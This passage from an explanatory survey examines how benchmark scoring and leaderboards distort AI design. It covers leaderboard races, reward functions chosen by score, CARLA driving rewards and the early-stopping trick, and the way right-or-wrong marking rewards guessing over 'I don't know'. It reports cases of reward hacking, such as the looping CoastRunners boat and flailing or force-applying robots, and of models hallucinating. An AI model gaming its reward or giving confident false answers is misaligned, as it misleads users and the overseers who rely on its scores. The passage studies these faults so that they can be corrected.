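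The number *c* in the X-ray company's cost formula is a ratio of two such weights. The company can copy the benchmark's weights just by changing *c*, so adopting the wrong goal takes almost no effort.

Real designers may not know exactly which abilities a benchmark rewards, but they can learn from their results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies that compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. The companies never see the benchmarks' true weights, so each starts with a rough estimate and corrects it whenever a score differs from its prediction. On average, the benchmarks give more weight than customers do to reasoning and coding, and less to communication early in a run and to safety later on. A simulated company that follows its scores therefore invests in the wrong mix of abilities, although nobody programmed it to game the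 benchmarks. But Dave and colleagues chose the mismatched weights, and they offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses. It makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that real companies behave this way.

### An audit of real test questions

Haupt and colleagues also used their theory to examine questions in OLMES, a standard collection of language model tests that includes MMLU. They used workers' preferences as their measure of what society values. In an earlier survey, 1,500 workers had rated how much they wanted AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. Haupt and colleagues grouped the tasks into 24 kinds of mental work, such as scheduling or interpreting information for others. They then used a language model to pick the five kinds that each test question drew on most.

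Few questions matched what workers wanted. When the researchers weighted the matches by importance, only 6% fell on activities where workers welcome AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, while between 27% and 29% fell on activities where they want little AI or none. Mathematics questions did especially badly, as each of the 52 in the comparison suited workers' wishes less well than at least one general-knowledge question.

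The mathematics result depends heavily on whose wishes count. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, firms, students, scientists, safety and long-term innovation. An engineer who benefits from a new theorem might rank the questions in the opposite order, and a survey about daily tasks would miss that benefit. The finding shows how an audit could work under one stated view of welfare, but it is poor evidence that benchmarks contain too much mathematics.

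The audit also estimated the cheapest way to improve a small language model on each question. Fine-tuning on worked examples was cheapest for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for about a third, and pretraining for 14%. Improving the model on the pretraining questions cost a median of 29 times as much as improving it on the fine-tuning questions. A benchmark that counts all questions equally therefore gives designers a reason to fine-tune first and put off the abilities that need expensive pretraining.

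The estimates for individual questions are very rough. A question about tricks with trained dogs ranked 1,489th from the cheapest, but its rank could plausibly be anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd.

To measure noise, the researchers compared training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Results varied most on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. HellaSwag's makers chose wrong answers that would fool weak models. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag had about three times as much noise as MMLU, so a designer who dislikes risk has less reason to work on a test like HellaSwag.

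Both sets of models were far smaller than the leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues do not know in which direction this biases the results. The language model that matched questions with kinds of work agreed only moderately well with two human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and the check covered just 28 questions. The audit also includes no calculation of *v*\* for a real benchmark and no observations of a company changing its plans in response to a score.

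### Rewards that depend on rank

In the model above, every extra point is rewarded, whereas leaderboards reward a point only when it moves a system past a rival. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) described the effect on language research at the time. In its example, a simple statistical program gets 78% on a task, an older kind of neural network gets 81%, and the leader gets 92%. A lightweight, inexpensive system with about 85% accuracy might suit many users, but it would not take first place, so the leaderboard gives designers little reason to build it.

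Most leaderboards also left out the cost of running a system. OpenAI's GPT-3 set records on several tasks in 2020, although it was too large for most researchers to reproduce and OpenAI restricted access to it. Robustness and fairness affected a system's rank only if they raised its score.

Designers built cheaper systems even though leaderboards did not reward them, because users wanted lower bills. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitated and kept 97% of its language ability. They also wanted leaderboards to publish running costs so that users could make their own rankings. Demand from users can make up for a benchmark's omissions when users notice what is missing. They notice a slow system immediately, but they may never discover that a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

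### A race with no resting point

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats competition for rank as a game. Each designer's model has some underlying quality, and the designer can raise the model's score with extra training aimed at the benchmark. The designer's payoff is the reward for the model's rank minus the cost of that training. The outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no designer could increase its payoff by changing only its own effort.

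Suppose two designers compete on a benchmark where first place is worth $1 million more than second. The first designer's model is slightly better, but the second could overtake it with $10,000 of extra training. If neither trains for the benchmark, the second designer gains by spending the $10,000. The first then gains by spending enough to retake the lead, and they keep outspending each other until overtaking again would cost the second designer more than $1 million. At that point, the second designer does best to spend nothing. The first is then wasting its money, because it would lead without any extra training. But if it cuts its spending to zero, the second can again overtake it for $10,000, so whatever the two budgets are, at least one designer would gain by changing its own.

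Chen and colleagues prove the general result for any number of designers. In a stable outcome, the designer in last place would put no effort into training for the benchmark, since that effort wouldn't improve its rank. The next designer up could then keep its rank without any effort, and the same reasoning applies to each designer up to first place. So the only possible stable outcome is one in which nobody trains for the benchmark. But that outcome isn't stable if even one designer would gain more from passing the rival just above it than it would lose by making the effort.

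They also prove that any stable outcome would rank the models correctly. Suppose a weaker model ranked above a stronger one. Its designer must have thought the higher rank worth the training it took. The stronger model needs less training to reach the same score, so its designer would have even more reason to take that rank, and the outcome would not be stable. The proof assumes that extra training brings diminishing returns and that a stronger model's head start does not shrink as the target score rises. Leaderboards in this theoretical model fail because designers always have a reason to tune a little more, so the ranking never settles, and anyone who looks at it during the race may find a weaker model on top.

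To test these assumptions, the researchers trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on Winogrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to. They treated size as a stand-in for quality, and the curves fit the assumptions. They estimated that 18 more training steps, or 144 examples, would let one model overtake the next larger one, which is a tiny effort for a company. Because overtaking is easy when scores are close, Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on tests that leading models have nearly mastered and on new tests on which they all do poorly. They also show that tune-before-test can restore a stable outcome.

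The theorem rules out only stable outcomes in which each designer picks a definite amount of effort. It doesn't cover designers who vary their effort unpredictably, so it doesn't show that leaderboards can never settle. Chen and colleagues do not measure what a higher rank is worth to real companies, and they assume that designers know how good their rivals' models are and that scores contain no luck. Luck would make the competition less intense, because a tiny lead would then raise a designer's chance of winning only slightly. In Haupt and colleagues' version with two competing designers, a stable outcome exists if the scores are noisy enough relative to the size of the prize. The designers still duplicate effort in that version, since only the winner's model goes into use.

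Even a stable ranking could be the wrong one for users. Chen and colleagues give each model a single number for quality, and when they allow for several abilities, they combine them using the benchmark's weights. A ranking can be correct by this measure and still reflect the wrong goal. On the X-ray leaderboard, System A would keep first place in a stable outcome because it is the most accurate.

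### Prizes for invention and prizes for tuning

In Chen and colleagues' game, designers can spend money only on training for the benchmark, so a bigger prize leads them to spend more on it. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who choose between two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as inventing a new method, produces something useful beyond the contest. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of standard settings, raises only the contest score. The host wants creative effort but sees only the score, which rises with both kinds.

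Any good project involves some routine tuning, so Qiu and colleagues judge how much is too much by comparing each contestant with the same person working alone, without rivals or prizes. They call it "benchmark hacking" when someone invents less and tunes more in the contest than alone. In their model, contestants below a certain level of ability always do this and those above it do not. Invention raises abler contestants' scores more, while routine tuning raises everyone's equally, so tuning is the easier way for less able contestants to move up.

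They also conclude that hosts should give more of the prize money to the top ranks, because the strongest contestants then invent more. The weaker ones tune more, but the host mainly cares about the winning model. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who argue that a large gap between first and second place starts the race, but the effect depends on what the strongest designers can do with extra effort. A big prize may encourage invention when they still have promising ideas to develop, but it encourages practising for the test when that is the only way to get ahead. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest fits the first case, and the near-ties on an almost mastered benchmark fit the second.

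Qiu and colleagues assume that experienced people working alone divide their effort sensibly. But in their model, a lone contestant also benefits from a higher score on the same measure. Their definition of hacking therefore covers only the harm that competition adds, not any harm the measure would cause without it. For example, an X-ray company that would have trained for accuracy even without rivals is not hacking by this definition, although the hospital still gets the wrong system.

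The model also predicts that if AI tools make routine effort productive enough, even the most able contestants will stop inventing and scores will no longer indicate ability. This assumes that AI helps only with routine work. That assumption is hard to defend, because even the Fields medallists who object to AI companies' methods accept that AI can now solve major problems in mathematics.

### Companies that keep different strengths

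If designers all follow the same scores, their systems might be expected to become more alike. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The data covered 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They adjusted the ratings of each company's best model for its overall strength and for each category's difficulty, to see whether the company did better or worse in a category than its overall strength would suggest.

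The researchers found no profile common to all companies. Models from different companies resembled each other about as much as they would if the results had been shuffled at random. Of 104 combinations of company and category, 29 stayed a relative strength or a relative weakness in every quarter. For example, Cohere consistently did better than expected in creative writing, and Anthropic consistently did worse than expected in English. The other 75 switched between strength and weakness at least once. The differences between companies' profiles grew at first and later shrank. This is decent evidence against competition forcing every company into the same profile, though it could still have a weaker effect in that direction.

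Raman and colleagues attribute the lasting differences to comparative advantage. A company that can improve its coding cheaply gets more wins from a dollar spent there than from one spent on creative writing, even if the leaderboard weights the two equally. Companies with similar methods and costs would tend to build similar models. The scoring rule also matters, and Raman and colleagues cite work by Kate Donahue and Manish Raghavan, who found that ranking models by plain win rate can encourage sameness, while some weighted versions reward specializing.

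Companies did work on their weaknesses. For every additional 10 points a company trailed the leader in a category, its next top model improved by an additional 4.8 points in that category. Random error could create part of this pattern, because if a model's rating is too low by chance, its successor's improvement looks bigger than it is. Using a smaller set of votes, Raman and colleagues estimated that such errors would account for only about 1 of the 4.8 points.

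These results provide little evidence about whether companies pursue the intended goal. The ratings cover only what voters notice in a conversation, so companies could differ in all eight categories and still neglect the same unmeasured quality. Raman and colleagues also stress that their data cannot show that leaderboards caused any of the changes.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. In Chen and colleagues' game, smaller gaps make overtaking easier and the race harder to stop. But usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers sharing that usage grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. If second or fifth place now brings plenty of customers, first place is worth less,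 and designers have less reason to compete for it. Raman and colleagues do not measure which of the two effects is larger.

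## Choosing a reward function by its benchmark score

In economic models of competition, the designer decides where to put effort. In reinforcement learning, the designer must also define a goal by writing a reward function, and most designers find this function by trial and error.

### How the score picks the reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes this process as a loop in which the designer proposes a reward function, trains a system on it, evaluates the system's behaviour, revises the reward and trains again. Researchers jokingly call the loop "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

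In one of the study's examples, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. Eureka, a program that automates the loop, prompted a language model to write eight reward functions, each a sum of several terms, such as points for reaching the button and for pressing it. It then used each function to train a separate policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the reward function that produced the best policy, and the language model revised it for the next round.

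The reward guides the arm during training, while designers use the benchmark score, here the success rate, to choose which reward function to keep. Because an untrained arm almost never presses the button, designers add smaller rewards for behaviour that seems to lead towards success, a practice called reward shaping.

The study states the designer's problem as a formula:

*R*\* = the reward function *R* with the highest expected *F*(*A*(*R*))

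*A*(*R*) is the policy that training produces from the reward *R*, and *F* is that policy's benchmark score. The formula does not require *R* to describe the task well. A reward is chosen if training on it leads to a high score, so the intended goal affects the choice only through *F*.

Suppose a designer of self-driving cars penalizes sudden braking in the reward function because passengers dislike it. If the benchmark ignores comfort and the car scores slightly higher without the penalty, a designer who chooses the reward function by its benchmark score will remove the penalty.

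Choosing rewards this way is sensible when the score measures the goal well, as it does for pressing a button. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case in which the score measured the goal badly. The boat that circled to hit the same targets was in CoastRunners, a racing game that OpenAI had put in an internal benchmark, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. The boat scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing. Because the game's points served as both reward and score, the fault did not show in the score, and somebody had to watch the boat to find it.

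### Driving rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. It examined ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. Eight research teams explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written the reward as a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily.

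Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which adds hints about how to behave to the reward. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the lane, overtake other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or keep the steering wheel straight. These habits often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated the hints from the goal.

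Knox and colleagues tested what the reward functions implied about safety by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher total than the parked car.

One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator widely used by researchers. Its reward function gave one point per metre of progress and deducted just 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometre trip, a car would get 1,003 points for arriving safely, 501 for crashing halfway and none for staying parked. A car therefore scores higher by setting off than by staying parked, even if it is certain to crash.

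The other two rewards ranked parking above crashing, so Knox and colleagues asked how high the risk of a crash could be under each before parking scored better than driving. One, from a paper about crossing intersections, subtracted 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a safe crossing takes four seconds and that time runs out after 20.

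| Outcome | Time steps | Points for time | Points for outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Let *p* be the chance of crossing safely. Trying to cross and staying put have the same expected total when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1

which gives *p* = 0.835. The reward therefore favours setting off as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one attempt in six. As a crossing is only about 20 metres long, that is one crash for every 110 metres of driving.

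A penalty of 10 looks severe beside a reward of 1, which may be why nobody noticed. By the same equation, a designer who would accept no more than one crash per 100,000 safe crossings, or roughly 2,000 kilometres, would need a penalty of about 180,000.

None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such drivers and still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The calculations also rest on assumptions about distances and speeds, though changing these would hardly close a gap of that size.

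A car trained on such a reward will not necessarily crash. Under the CARLA reward, arriving safely still earns twice as much as crashing halfway, so training favors safe arrival when the car can manage it. The fault matters when safe arrival is doubtful, such as in a snowstorm that would keep a sensible driver at home. A designer who judges the reward by how the trained car drives in ordinary conditions may never notice the fault.

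Low crash penalties can also help with training. A car that is just starting to learn crashes often, and if the penalty for each crash is very high, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but would deal with it by starting from a car that already drives fairly well, or by gradually raising the penalty to its proper value as the car improves. The low penalty would then be a temporary training aid instead of part of the stated goal.

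Trial and error catches some faults. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers and think designers had probably tuned them away. The remaining faults don't show up in a score or a quick look at the car. Most of the closely examined papers that used reward shaping judged the trained cars by separate measures of performance and never reported the total reward. Readers therefore couldn't easily tell whether a car crashed often because it had learned badly or because its reward function penalized crashes only lightly.

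Shaping is still common in driving research. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for reaching points along the route, pointing in the right direction and steering smoothly. Passengers care about smooth steering, so it may belong in the goal, but reaching a particular point along the route has little value in itself.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

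A reward function chosen for its results may owe its success to the algorithm the designer happened to use. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this overfitting a reward to an algorithm. A reward is overfit if it outperforms some alternative reward with the algorithm and settings on which the designer tuned it, but does worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Performance here is measured by success at the actual task, not by how much reward the system collects.

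The test used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest one gives 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

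Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with one algorithm, changing only its settings. One setting was the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Reward functions that ranked high under some settings did not reliably rank high under others. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

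With one of these rewards, agents stayed fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. These averages come from 1,000 further runs, so the difference is not due to chance. The rankings used only ten runs per reward, so chance probably explains part of the low correlations.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Across 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. However, two of the algorithms did best with the same reward, the plain one that specifies only the task.

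These results matter for benchmarks that compare algorithms. If a team tunes a reward on its own algorithm and then uses the same reward to test a rival algorithm, the rival may score worse only because the reward does not suit it. Booth and colleagues advise researchers to write two rewards, one to state the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn the task.

They also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so the word "expert" overstates the experience of some of them. Each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings in an hour-long session. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten, which made the study a small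 contest.

Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that misstated the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many failed when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best strategy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though each number looks reasonable by itself. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points at every step, while one that sets out for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way.

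According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause was that 83% of participants judged how good each state was in isolation. Only 30% mentioned that algorithms add up rewards over time. Almost all participants also added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfit it. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if the same person had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that kept agents fed for about 138,000 steps with one of these algorithms, and submitted another that kept them fed for about 1,000.

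This test is rather lenient, because a participant who made several attempts had several chances to fail it. The bonus also depended only on how the submitted combination performed, so participants had no reason to care whether their reward would work with another algorithm. This resembles a leaderboard, where an entrant submits a single system and gains nothing from a reward that others could reuse.

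Booth and colleagues studied only one problem, Hungry Thirsty, which is a toy. The habit they examined is common, though. In their separate survey, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error to design their latest reward. The same sensitivity may also exist in driving. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a standard algorithm failed to learn from a popular shaped reward once researchers increased the amount of data in each training update.

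### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now propose and revise reward functions, so the design loop runs much faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods and two of its own on 21 simulated robot tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. In most methods, each search ran for five rounds, with eight reward functions per round and a policy trained on each function.

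Most of the methods choose a winner by a number that comes with the benchmark, either its success rate or its reference reward, which is the reward function the benchmark's makers wrote. The researchers hid the reference reward from the language model but let these methods rank policies by it. The other methods have a model judge images of the robot instead of using the benchmark's numbers.

Choosing by score did produce gains that carried over to other tasks. The researchers developed one of their methods by trying 24 configurations on four tasks and keeping the one that scored best. That method and a close variant took the top two places on the tasks not used in development. This is good evidence that the improvement was more than luck on the original four, though success was again measured by a benchmark score.

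The rewards did not move closer to the benchmark makers' own statement of the goal. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and this reference reward, on a scale where 0 means the two rewards have the same best policies and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, a set of object-handling tasks, the first rewards were already fairly close, at about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference did not lead to higher scores. A reference reward is only its maker's attempt to state the goal, so moving away from it is not always a loss. But a rising score does not mean that the reward describes the task better.

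To see whether high scores reflected good behaviour, two raters watched 257 video clips of trained policies. For each clip they rated how fully the robot had completed its task. For most clips they also rated naturalness, or how closely the robot's manner matched what they expected. The correlation between completion ratings and scores depended heavily on the set of tasks:

| Task set | What the simulated robots do | Clips | Correlation of completion ratings with scores | 95% interval |
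|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Handle objects such as drawers and buttons | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Run, hop, swim, reach or balance | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | Help a person, for example with eating | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | Walk or crawl with a human-shaped body | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| All | | 257 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

The low figures have different causes. On Assistax, the raters often could not see whether the robot's tool was touching the person, and they gave higher marks than the benchmark did, so the benchmark score may well have been right. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower marks than the benchmark, whose reference reward gives credit for moving forward in the right posture even if the movement hardly resembles walking or crawling.

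Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, with some flailing wildly. To check that this was not just an artifact of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the reference rewards are faulty, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what looks natural. The nine unnatural policies are weaker evidence, because policies with low scores looked unnatural too, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were at the bottom of the scale.

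In the most worrying example, an Assistax robot whose task was to scratch a person's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. Until the benchmark's maker penalizes such force more heavily, a loop that chooses reward functions by this score may select one that leads to it.

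Both raters co-wrote the study and knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. Their ratings overlapped on only 24 clips for completion, with a correlation of 0.83, and 17 for naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54. Only 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness. The study shows that the loop can reward bizarre or harmful behaviour on particular tasks, but its sample is too small to show how often this happens.

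Having a model judge the robot did not solve the problem. For poor policies, the model's ratings matched the benchmark about as well as human ratings did, but for the best policies they were about twice as far off. The judge is therefore least reliable when a method uses it to choose between good policies.

### Stopping early on the CARLA leaderboard

None of these studies shows designers changing a system's goal to climb a public leaderboard. A clear case comes from the CARLA simulator, which also hosts a contest in which self-driving systems follow long routes through simulated towns. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) explain how they raised their score by making their car stop.

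Under the rules at the time, a car's driving score was the percentage of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1 and shrank with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.5, for example, and running a red light by 0.7. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that each kilometre of their car's driving multiplied the factor by 0.43 on average. For a route of 10.3 kilometres, the expected score after *d* kilometres was therefore

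score = 100 × (*d* / 10.3) × 0.43^*d*

Each additional kilometre adds the same amount of route completion but cuts the penalty factor by more than half. The expected score peaks at about 4.2 after 1.18 kilometres and falls to about 0.02 if the car drives the whole route at this rate of infractions.

The team programmed the car to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. On a set of 20 long routes, its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 while the share of the route it completed fell from 68.5% to 11.5%. Stopping early also raised the score, from 1.08 to 3.73, for a model trained without data from the test town. Zimmerlin and colleagues say that the gain reflects no improvement in driving.

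Their entries came first and second in the two tracks of the 2024 CARLA contest. They argue that the rules forced teams to stop early to remain competitive, and the CARLA team confirmed that participants had worked out this strategy and were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. They also point out that no leading entry completed more than 18.1% of the distance on the hidden test routes, though low completion alone cannot prove that every team stopped on purpose, since poor driving systems also get stuck.

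This car had learned by imitating another driving program, so its designers did not change a reward function. They added the stopping rule by hand, which makes the case unusually clear. They knew the contest organizers wanted cars to reach their destinations, but a car could rank higher by stopping early. The designers published the trick and proposed a new scoring formula, and the cars were stranded only in a simulator.

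Knox and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem in 2021. They noted that a taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but they would much rather use the second.

CARLA changed the penalty in March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is now 1 / (1 + *k*), where *k* is the sum of a car's infractions weighted by severity. If infractions happen at a steady rate and their weighted sum over a full route would be *K*, a car that completes a fraction *x* of the route scores 100*x* / (1 + *Kx*). This always rises with *x*, so driving further raises the score. A car can still score higher by stopping just before a probable collision, and passengers and pedestrians would presumably prefer that too. For example, a car with no other infractions scores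 90 if it stops after 90% of the route, but only 50 if it hits a pedestrian and then finishes.

The benchmark's formula matters even more when designers build it into the reward. *CaRL* replaces the usual sum of hints with a reward for completing the route. Infractions either reduce that reward or end the drive, which cuts it short. These are essentially the ingredients of CARLA's driving score. The system scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark called longest6 v2, far ahead of other reinforcement learning systems with more complex rewards. Such a reward avoids the side effects of hints about lane position or steering, but it also trains the car on any flaw in the scoring formula. Under the old penalty, a car trained on the driving score itself could have learned to stop early without anyone adding a rule.

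## How scoring rules for language models change what they are trained to do

The designers of CaRL chose to build a benchmark's formula into their reward. Designers of language models often do the same without much of a choice. When they use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is also how most benchmarks mark answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from MIT, notes that almost all successful training of this kind uses such a reward. A fault in this scoring rule can then affect a model twice, through the reward and again when the designer keeps the version with the best benchmark score.

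Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so some benchmark makers let people vote between two answers instead. For programming, they run automated tests, but both methods have faults too.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Someone who asks for a date wants the correct one or, if the model doesn't know it, an "I don't know".

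Right-or-wrong marking gives "I don't know" nothing. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. On average the guess earns

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

When wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and its expected score is higher if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the marker will accept, and they call the proof trivial.

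The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their best guesses on the other 40 are right a quarter of the time. Model A answers "I don't know" to all 40, while Model B guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
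| Model B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Model B scores ten points higher than Model A under right-or-wrong marking, although it has no more knowledge and gives users 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains some invented details. They therefore expect little from adding another test for hallucinations, because a model that did well on it by declining to guess would score lower on nearly all the other benchmarks.

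Their explanation covers pretraining as well as marking. No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model cannot work out a birthday that rarely appears in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong benchmarks give designers a reason not to teach this too thoroughly.

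### Charging for wrong answers

A benchmark maker can correct the rule by making wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *k* points and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some chance *t* of being right, the benchmark maker sets *k* / (1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

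*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues give 2, which is a slip, since their own formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering under four penalties.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
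| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, including in India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark makers to add them to the main benchmarks, not just to special tests, and to state *t* in the instructions for each question. If the instructions omit *t*, whether a cautious or a bold model ranks higher depends on a penalty that the designers weren't told. If the instructions state *t*, one model can do best at every threshold by declining exactly the questions where its chance of being right is below *t*.

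Somebody still has to choose *t*, which plays the same role as *c* in the X-ray company's cost formula, and the right value depends on who is using the model. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm done in real use, but they think this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user, so they settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but public. Their scheme also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so a date one day out loses as many points as a date a century out.

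Their theorem shows what a designer gains in score by letting a model guess, but not what happens in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that training with a right-or-wrong reward often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, and increases the rate of wrong answers on kinds of problems outside the training. Its remedy is to have the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and to subtract a Brier score from the usual reward. This score is the squared gap between *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence then earns 0 − 0.9² = −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. The model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model still gains from getting more answers right.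 The paper proves that rewards of this type lead to accurate answers with stated confidence that matches the chance of being right, and its trained models improved in both respects. A designer can thus fix the reward without waiting for benchmark makers to change their scoring, but on a benchmark that ignores stated confidence, the model may still rank below one that guesses more freely.

### How often current models guess

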